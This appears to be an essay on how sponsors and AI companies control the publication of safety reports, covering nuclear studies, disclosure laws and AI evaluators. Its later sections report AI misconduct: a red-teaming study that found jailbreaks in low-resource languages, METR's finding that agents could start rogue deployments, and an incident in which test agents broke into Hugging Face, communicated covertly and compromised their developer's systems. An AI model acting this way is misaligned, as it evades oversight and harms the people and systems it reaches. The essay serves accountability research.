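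More than three years after September 2001, the Commission had not finished its own analyses of spent fuel, and the committee found its slow pace worrying. The committee also thought secrecy was hindering repairs. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, was modelling aircraft crashes into nuclear plants while Sandia National Laboratories did similar work for the Commission. Classification rules kept the institute from seeing Sandia's physical tests, which would have helped it check its models. When the institute finished, the Commission put its results under a security restriction too, and some of the analysts who had produced them lost access, the National Research Council reported.

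The committee delivered its classified report in July 2004, and the argument over the public version began the next month. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission record, the academies asked the Commission on 12 November to review a proposed unclassified report. The committee was still working on the text in late January 2005, when it met the Commission's chairman, Nils Diaz, and two other commissioners, according to the National Research Council.

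On 14 March, Diaz answered the study in a letter to the chairmen of six congressional committees and subcommittees. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) agreed with many of the committee's points but called some of its attack scenarios "unreasonable" and said some recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. It told Congress that the academies' proposed public reports had been "inappropriate for public release". The commission also made its criticisms public before any version of the report was available to the public.

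The letter's main example of a poorly supported recommendation overstated the committee's finding. The letter gave the finding as "that earlier movement of spent fuel from pools into dry storage would be prudent". The actual finding, quoted in a longer document enclosed with the letter, was that the Commission *might* decide that earlier movement would be prudent at some plants, depending on the results of further analysis. The public version adds that engineering and cost-benefit studies should come before any such decision. A careful reader could have caught the discrepancy by comparing the letter with its enclosure, but the committee could not publish its own report to settle the matter. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the study's director called the Commission's account "incomplete and less-than-accurate".

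The enclosure prints 13 of the 14 findings, one without some of its details. The Commission withheld the finding about the fires and referred Congress to a secret attachment. It still published its reply to that finding, that a fire capable of releasing large amounts of radiation was extremely unlikely, three weeks before the public received the warning about the fires.

The Commission defended its caution as a balance between the public's right to know and its own duty to protect information that terrorists could use. That duty is a good reason to withhold details of how an attack would work, and the academies accepted such deletions. The National Research Council told readers that the public version contains every finding and recommendation from the classified report, some of them slightly reworded, and leaves out details that might help an attacker exploit a weakness. But the duty to protect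 information does not explain the long wait for the conclusions, since the Commission had itself printed most of them in March. In a letter of May 2005, Diaz told Representative Edward Markey that the version released on 6 April contained the "vast majority" of the information in the text that the academies had submitted for review, but he did not say what the rest was.

The Commission could have argued that it needed time to make the pools safer before publication, but it did not give this reason in its letters on the delay. It had issued new guidance to plant operators in February 2005 and given them until the end of August to carry out any additional measures. It could also contact every operator privately and order changes, which DHS could not do for the whole grid. This argument would have supported a delay until September, but the Commission agreed to publication in April.

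It is not clear what broke the deadlock. Representative David Price had asked in February when the report would appear. In March a coalition of critics accused the Commission of contradicting itself and repeatedly demanding revisions in the name of security (NC WARN, *coalition decries withholding of report damaging to nuclear industry groups*, 2005). On 28 March The Washington Post revealed that the classified report had found the pools vulnerable to attack, according to Salon's *A widening pool of nuclear worries* (2005). The next day the Commission gave the academies the results of a new staff review, and the two sides reached agreement on 30 March (Diaz's letter to Price, 2005). Although the Post article is an obvious explanation, the staff had probably begun their review before it appeared, since they could hardly have completed one overnight, and pressure from Congress had been building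 for longer.

The Commission should not be blamed for all of the nine months, because some of that time was spent on drafting and on real disagreements about sensitive details. Criticising the report while still keeping it from the public is much harder to defend. Doing so gave the Commission an advantage in the argument without protecting anything.

### The unpublished AI red-teaming study

The grid and spent-fuel reports eventually came out, but a study of AI systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had still not appeared in September 2025, when a participant complained about this in a blog post.

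In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, as part of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Company representatives were present as the researchers tested systems including Meta's language model Llama, Synthesia's video avatar generator, the AI platform Anote, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco.

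The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. When they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, Llama explained how to join terrorist groups. Other systems gave out personal data or guidance for cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for judging AI risks and found that some of its categories were too vague to be useful.

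The participants' report covered the vulnerabilities and the exploits they had used. The blogger noted in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report had been due around January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity and inclusion was the reason. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

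NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so there is no official explanation to check. The political explanation is plausible but rests mainly on unnamed sources, and the timing alone cannot confirm it. It also does not put all the blame on Trump's officials, since, if the sources are right, the decision was made in anticipation of what the new administration might want. A former NIST employee said that it had been "very difficult" to publish such work even under President Biden.

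NIST would have had a reasonable security argument for withholding the exploits themselves, as the AAIMES Network advises. Fixing the flaws would not remove all the danger, because Meta cannot repair copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. But that argument would not justify withholding the number of exploits, the kinds of harm they led to, or the weaknesses in NIST's framework. GAO later showed that an agency can publish a useful account of dangerous chatbot behaviour without including the prompts.

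NIST did publish a report on ARIA's pilot evaluation, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. In the pilot, five organisations submitted seven AI applications for testing. The report's publication is evidence against a general ban on such work, though it does not explain what happened to the red-teaming report. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for this kind of testing but also asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. The administration may therefore have objected to some of the subjects rather than to red-teaming itself.

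The unpublished report also had no strong institution to push for its release. The academies had presidents who could write to DHS and a reputation that made their complaints newsworthy, and they still needed five years to get their report released. The participants in Arlington could talk to reporters, but no outside body was pressing NIST, which ran the programme, for a decision.

### Sponsor control as a conflict of interest

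An agency has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to release a report that judges its own work. The conflict exists even when its officials act in good faith. An official who fears helping terrorists and one who fears a hostile congressional hearing will both prefer a longer review, which does little harm to either of them. DHS had this conflict over the grid report, which ended with a list of recommendations for the department. NIST had it too, because its framework had performed poorly. AI companies can be in the same position when they control what outside evaluators may publish.

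The Commission's conflict was the most serious. It funded the spent-fuel study, held much of the secret information the committee needed, received some of the committee's sharpest criticism and then reviewed the public version. The committee had recommended that an independent organisation assess the security of stored fuel. The Commission agreed that independent assessment was desirable but replied that it was an independent regulator, and pointed to its inspector general, its advisory committees and GAO. GAO was a separate body and was already examining nuclear security, but the others were part of the Commission or advised it.

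Agencies also withhold expert reports without claiming any danger from attackers. In 2011, while the grid report was still classified, DHS refused to release another grid study it had requested, from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The study examined solar storms, a natural hazard. DHS withheld every page under a legal privilege for internal deliberations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *space weather* (2011). JASON had doubted the most catastrophic predictions about solar storms and asked for a "fully transparent" analysis of the risk. Officials need some room to take candid advice in private, but withholding the study kept JASON's challenge out of the public debate.

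An agency that delays releasing a report can also cite the report's age as a reason to keep withholding it. In 2003 an office in the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages American nuclear weapons, wanted to withhold a 35-page report by the agency's own advisory committee. An official quoted in Government Executive's *Energy Department might not release disbanded committee's report* (2003) said that the office considered the information "dated" and "sensitive", although the committee had finished the report only that spring. Old information can mislead readers, but an agency can solve that problem by printing the date and inviting an update, as the academies did with the grid report.

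Bringing in reviewers with less at stake may help. During the spent-fuel dispute, the Commission asked other executive agencies for advice on what it could release. Those agencies were part of the government and may have shared its caution, but the committee had not criticised their work on spent fuel. Diaz told Markey that the Commission was changing its procedures based on what it had learned from them, and that future reviews should be faster.

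## What disclosure laws require

Since 1997, federal law has required the National Academy of Sciences to publish the advice its committees give to government agencies, even when part of that advice has to stay secret. Lawyers still call this rule section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, although Congress has moved it to section 1014 of title 5 of the federal code.

Under the U.S. Code's current *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may use an Academy committee's advice only if the agency did not manage or control the committee and the Academy met several disclosure requirements. The Academy must name the committee's members, publish short biographies of them and let the public comment on the choice. It must open to the public the meetings at which the committee gathers data from outsiders, and release brief summaries of the committee's other meetings.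 It must also publish the final report and then name the principal outside reviewers who read the draft.

The Academy may withhold material that is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request records from federal agencies. If a report contains such material, the Academy must publish an "abbreviated version of the report that does not disclose those matters", so it cannot lawfully withhold the whole report because of a few exempt passages.

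However, Congress did not set a minimum for what an abbreviated version must contain, require the Academy to mark its cuts, or set a deadline for release. The Academy must release meeting summaries "as soon as practicable", but Congress did not apply that requirement to the final report, so the five-year wait for the grid report did not break any deadline in section 15.

### Why Congress wrote section 15

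Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it feared that advisory committees were multiplying without oversight. Ordinary committees must open most of their meetings to the public, and a federal official with the power to adjourn must attend. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which judged the bird flu papers, works under these rules. The National Academy of Sciences believed its committees were exempt, but a federal appeals court ruled otherwise in early 1997, in a case about an Academy committee responsible for a guide to the care of laboratory animals.

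The Academy asked Congress for relief, and GAO's *The National Academy of Sciences and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) recorded its reasons. The Academy said that sponsors might press a committee to change its draft, that open deliberations could stifle debate, and that readers might remember the first draft even if the committee later changed it. Each committee would also need a government charter, which the Academy expected to take 6 to 12 months.

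GAO asked 12 current and former committee members whether they would serve if deliberations were open. Two said they would, three said they probably would not, and six said it would depend on the topic. The Academy had picked the 12 with some input from GAO, so their answers are weak evidence about scientists in general. Fear of pressure from sponsors was reasonable, but section 15 did not remove it. The spent-fuel committee later negotiated the public version of its report for months with an agency it had criticised.

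Congress sided with the Academy within the year. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) passed the House on 9 November and the Senate four days later, and became law on 17 December. The amendments exempted Academy committees from the main Act, retroactively to 1972, and added section 15, which set lighter duties for them. Committees could still deliberate in private, but their membership and conclusions had to be made public.

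Early on, the Academy appears to have rarely used the exemptions to close its data-gathering meetings. GAO found that in the first six months, 202 committees held 353 meetings and closed at least part of 300, mostly to draft reports. They closed only seven data-gathering meetings under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. The Academy posted summaries for 270 of the 300, in about two weeks on average. The slowest took 124 days, which broke the Academy's own guidelines but not the law.

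### Who decides what is exempt

Section 15 allows an exception when "the Academy determines" that publication would disclose exempt matter. The sponsor has no formal say, but it often decides in practice when the material is classified, because the first of the Act's nine exemptions covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A committee member with a security clearance could face prosecution for publishing a classified passage, even if she thinks it deserves no protection.

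A second important exemption covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. For example, the Atomic Energy Act protects some security information about nuclear plants. Since 2015 a different statute has protected information about critical electric infrastructure, so a committee studying the grid today might face a restriction that did not exist in 2007.

Trade secrets and confidential commercial information have their own exemption, which the Supreme Court widened in 2019 in a case about grocery stores' sales. Before then, companies had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. Now information qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI company's internal test results would often meet that standard, even if they contained nothing dangerous.

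Agencies can also withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let an agency use this exemption to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if dams on the Mexican border failed. An attacker could have used the maps to choose a target. The exemption does not require anyone to weigh that danger against the interest of residents downstream, who could have used the maps to plan an escape.

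Until 2011, agencies withheld many documents about vulnerabilities under an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had stretched to cover material that might help people break the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about data on explosives stored at a naval base, but noted that the Navy could classify such data instead. The ruling thus gave agencies a reason to classify material that they might otherwise have withheld without classifying it.

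A finding is not exempt merely because it is sensitive or embarrassing. A label such as "for official use only" does not exempt information under the Act unless the information also fits one of the nine categories. An academy whose contract includes a broader security review might have to either break the contract or publish less than section 15 requires.

In 2016 Congress barred agencies from withholding exempt information unless another law prohibits disclosure or the agency can foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Section 15 refers only to the list of exemptions, so this test does not expressly bind the Academy.

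### Whether anyone can enforce the duty

Section 15 had been law for more than 26 years before a court decided a case under it, as far as the judge in that case knew. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, had sued the Academy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over an Academy committee that favourably reviewed the EPA's draft assessment of formaldehyde. It complained that the committee had no industry toxicologists, that some members had ties to the EPA, and that the summaries of closed meetings were cursory.

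Bates (2024) dismissed *American Chemistry Council, Inc. v. National Academy of Sciences* without deciding whether the committee had broken the law. The Act gives private parties no right to sue, so the association sought a court order compelling the Academy to perform its duties. Courts can issue that kind of order only to federal officers and agencies, and the Academy is a private corporation. The claim against the EPA failed because section 15 places the disclosure duties on the Academy and bars the agency from interfering, so the association could not show that the EPA had caused the Academy's alleged failures.

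Bates denied that this left section 15 without a remedy, because the association could challenge as arbitrary any EPA regulation of formaldehyde based on the report. That is some help to a chemical company but does little for a resident who wants to read a withheld report. Many reports never lead to a regulation, and a successful challenge would only stop the agency from relying on the advice. In 1998, a federal appeals court hearing a dispute over another Academy committee expressed serious doubt that barring an agency from using a report would help the people who had sued. An order to ignore a safety warning could leave them worse off.

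Someone who sued over a withheld report might do better than the chemical industry association did. Bates accepted that a person suffers a real injury when denied information that the statute guarantees. The association had trouble tracing that injury to the EPA, but the link is much more direct when a sponsor classifies a report or blocks its release. Bates also did not rule out a claim that an agency had controlled a committee so thoroughly that the Academy's violations became the agency's own. He had no reason to consider whether a security review could amount to control.

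A more practical route is to request the sponsor's copy of the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The Academy is not an agency and need not answer such requests, but the sponsor must answer them and release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal to a judge, who can read the disputed pages in private. The Protect Democracy Project is using the same law to seek the White House's AI testing framework. Judges usually defer to officials about damage to national security, so requests are most likely to succeed for unclassified reports.

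### The public-interest test in Britain

American officials can apply most exemptions without considering what the public would gain from disclosure, but British officials often have to consider it. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. A few exemptions are absolute, but the rest are "qualified", which means that the authority may refuse only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and must disclose if the two are equal.

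The qualified exemptions include national security, crime prevention, danger to health or safety, commercial interests and the formulation of government policy. Together they cover most reasons a sponsor might give for withholding an expert report.

If a resident asked a British regulator for the invented report on the water system, the regulator could argue that naming the dosing controller would help an attacker. It would also have to consider whether publication would speed up the repair and alert other utilities with the same controller. Wein's argument for publishing the milk paper, that publicity would make a slow industry act faster, would count legally in favour of disclosure here. A real request of this kind might instead fall under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which favour openness more strongly because they start from a presumption of disclosure.

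The authority itself first weighs whether to disclose, so a regulator that had approved the faulty controller would judge whether the public should know about it. But the requester can appeal without going to court, first by complaining to an independent information regulator, which can examine the withheld text, and then by going to a tribunal. When the authority refuses a request, it normally has to name the exemption and explain how it weighed the arguments for and against disclosure, but it can leave out any explanation that would itself reveal exempt information.

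The public interest test does not apply to information that the security services supplied or that relates to them, which is absolutely exempt. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, is part of a government department, so the public can request its unpublished reports. But the institute also works with the security services, and the department can withhold what they contributed without weighing the public interest.

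Disclosure under British law also depends on a request, and an authority can sometimes refuse to confirm that it holds a report. The Academy, by contrast, has to publish even if nobody asks.

### California's redaction rule

Freedom of information laws cover public bodies, but AI companies produce many of the assessments of their own systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, began to require some disclosure from these companies. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

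SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. When they release a new model, these companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

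California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a company make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

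If a developer found that its model could guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin, it could delete the name of the toxin and the step, and print a note explaining that it had removed two sentences to protect public safety. Readers would know that the assessment contained something dangerous, and a legislator could ask about it. Under section 15, the Academy could make the same cut without any indication that something had been removed.

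A developer might avoid having to publish a note justifying a redaction, because SB 53 only requires it to publish summaries of its assessments, and leaving a detail out of a summary is not obviously a redaction. If the company wrote only that it had tested for biological risks and judged its safeguards adequate, it could argue that it had redacted nothing. The law limits this tactic by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

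The law's definitions also let a company leave out some risks. Catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information a model provides if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Alberts defended the milk paper in similar terms, and Simonson's objection about assembled public facts applies here too. The words "substantially similar" allow for that objection, but the company is the first to judge whether the information is similar enough.

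Under California's SB 53, nobody checks the redactions before publication. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not name anyone who may read the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation, which would explain why companies have to keep it.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's public records law, reasoning that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an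 incident. The exemption covers the whole report, including its harmless parts. Instead of releasing shortened versions, the office will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, starting in 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had already agreed with lawmakers to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Companies do not have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

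The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the five-year retention period. It is stricter in other respects. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue.

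The amendments also removed a check on redactions. The bill that passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions federal law required, but the new transparency rules contain no such right. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for third-party auditors as well, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although the regulator may add to what companies must publish.

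New York, like California, exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. The exemption cites the wrong section of the Act for the internal-use assessments. A requester could try to exploit the mistake, but a court would probably follow the legislature's clear intent.

### The European Union's two versions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators much more information than the public. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2025, the companies that provide these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act lets the Commission fine the companies from August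 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each covered model, describing the risks, tests and safeguards. They may not redact this report unless national security law requires them to. That exception could matter if American officials classify part of a company's test results.

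Signatories publish a summarised version only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California law, the code does not require them to justify each removal to readers, and the company initially decides whether a public summary is necessary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it has not promised to publish a safety summary.

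Article 78 of the Act requires officials who read the full reports to keep them confidential to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Outside experts who help the Commission have the same duty.

People in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission may refuse to protect public security without weighing the benefits of disclosure. If it refuses on the ground of commercial interests, it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours release, and the requester can challenge its conclusion in court. Article 78 would give the Commission a strong argument for refusing to release a model report, so this right may have little practical effect. California and New York have exempted the reports they receive in confidence from equivalent requests.

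### Federal plans to replace the state rules

Federal law could override the rules in California and New York. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, and some questioned whether an executive order could block state legislation.

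In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The draft has a stronger check on withheld information than either state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors could then compare a company's public statements with the evidence. The developers would also have to disclose which risks they assessed before releasing a model, the results, and what they did in response. These requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

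The draft's prospects became harder to judge after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any congressional effort on AI was still unclear and that states might move faster.

California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. If a company tested a model with the government under a contract that kept the results secret, it could argue that SB 53 did not require it to publish them. The public might be unable to check that argument, because the contract could be secret too.

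### How the laws compare

| Law | Who decides what to withhold | Permitted grounds | Who sees the full text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15 (US) | The Academy, though officials control classified material | Freedom of Information Act exemptions | The Academy and usually the sponsor | No deadline and almost no way for readers to enforce it |
| Freedom of Information Act 2000 (UK) | The public authority, subject to appeal | Listed exemptions, most with a public-interest test | The authority and, on appeal, the regulator or tribunal | Somebody has to ask, and the security services are exempt |
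| SB 53 (California) | The company | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The company, which must keep it for five years | A vague summary may need no redactions |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The company | The same as California | The company, which must keep it for five years | The same as California |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | The company, for the public summary | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office | The public may get no summary, and the code is voluntary |

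The Academy wants people to read the reports it writes, so it has the least to gain from withholding them, but officials can stop it from publishing classified findings. AI companies have much more freedom under the newer laws to decide what to withhold, and they are usually judging their own products. California partly makes up for this by requiring them to justify redactions. The requirement would be even more useful if the law also named an outsider who could compare the justification with the redacted text.

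None of these laws requires a private AI evaluator to publish what it finds. Section 15 covers only the academies, so it does not apply when an agency hires a consulting firm or a research institute instead. Freedom of information laws can apply to an evaluator's report if a public body holds a copy, but not if the report is shared only between the evaluator and an AI company.

California and New York require large developers to disclose how extensively outside evaluators took part in their assessments. A developer could meet that requirement by naming the evaluator and describing its tests, without mentioning that the evaluator disagreed with the developer's conclusion. The ban on misleading statements might apply in an extreme case. Under the European code, companies send the AI Office available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

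SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from warning the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It does not protect warnings to the public, and it appears not to cover the staff of outside evaluators, who are not the developer's employees. SB 53 gives those staff no right to break a confidentiality agreement that their employer has signed with the developer.

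## What AI evaluators may publish, and who decides

A private AI evaluator has no legal duty to publish, so what the public can read depends mostly on the evaluator's contract with the AI company. The company has more bargaining power. An evaluator needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, read records of what the model did, or interview the people who built it. The company can test the model itself, invite a different evaluator, or go without one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had less choice over the spent-fuel study than an AI company has over an evaluation, because Congress had told the commission to have the study done.

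### Why evaluators have little bargaining power

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many evaluators can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. They also tend to have days rather than weeks to complete an evaluation. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice.

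Companies have reasons for these limits. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, and one that works with several companies might accidentally carry knowledge between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues add that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. American classification rules forbid officials to classify information for that reason.

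They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. But a non-disclosure agreement protects the company by restricting what the evaluator can publish. Under such an agreement, better access may improve the evaluator's judgement, but more of the evidence behind it is hidden from readers.

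METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has made many of its terms public. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. A company therefore cannot cut METR's budget, but it can refuse its next request for access.

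In its early work, METR tried out evaluation methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. There was also no formal agreement that the findings would affect the companies' release decisions. METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" the two models. Some later contracts let METR publish, but required it to submit certain reports to the company for approval first.

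METR also restricts what its own staff can say. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels of confidentiality and gave each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff used even when everyone in the conversation knew which model it was. Staff could use only public information when commenting on AI companies, and METR warned them that confirming they *lacked* access to something could reveal information. Companies can trust an evaluator that follows such rules, but outsiders are unlikely to hear from its staff that a company has refused them access.

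### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an attempt to get better terms. It examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones in early 2026, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

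Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public evidence about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

No company had the right to approve that public report. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for permission. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But each company kept control over its own information, and METR explained the consequences in a long footnote.

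The most serious concession allowed a company to leave for any reason, without METR announcing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw.

If companies can leave after reading their findings, an industry-wide report could understate how common serious problems are. Suppose METR finds a serious problem at two of ten companies, and one of the two leaves after reading about it. The public report would cover nine companies and describe a serious problem at one, a rate of 11% when the true rate was 20%. Readers could not correct for this without knowing how many companies had left. METR could publish that number without names, but so few companies build the most advanced models that readers might guess which one was missing.

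Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. It also said it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

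METR states at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because METR saw the missing material. But it doesn't cover other questions readers may have, such as which of two companies to buy from. California requires large developers to describe and justify the redactions in their own safety documents, but under METR's terms the same developers could cut facts from an outsider's report without explanation.

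METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It listed these omissions among the effects of needing good relations with the companies. Any careful evaluator drops claims it cannot defend, but readers cannot tell whether METR would have held flattering claims to the same standard. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, though legislators might have found those especially useful.

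Readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them. It said that it stood by its conclusions, that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability", and that future assessments needed clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, METR proposed how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation might take weeks or months.

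METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that gave it much less. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read supported this. But METR could not investigate two things OpenAI had already revealed: agents had been communicating without permission in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

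The agreement also limited METR to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which might shift some blame to the test's designers. It was still a fair question, because many of the agents that misbehaved had tasks they could not complete as intended.

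METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but not judge how well OpenAI had handled them. This left most of OpenAI's conduct unexamined, which weakens accountability in Bovens' sense.

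The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. METR warned that Sol had made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

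OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. Under one chart, METR warned that it might have rounded the figures in a way it was deliberately not describing.

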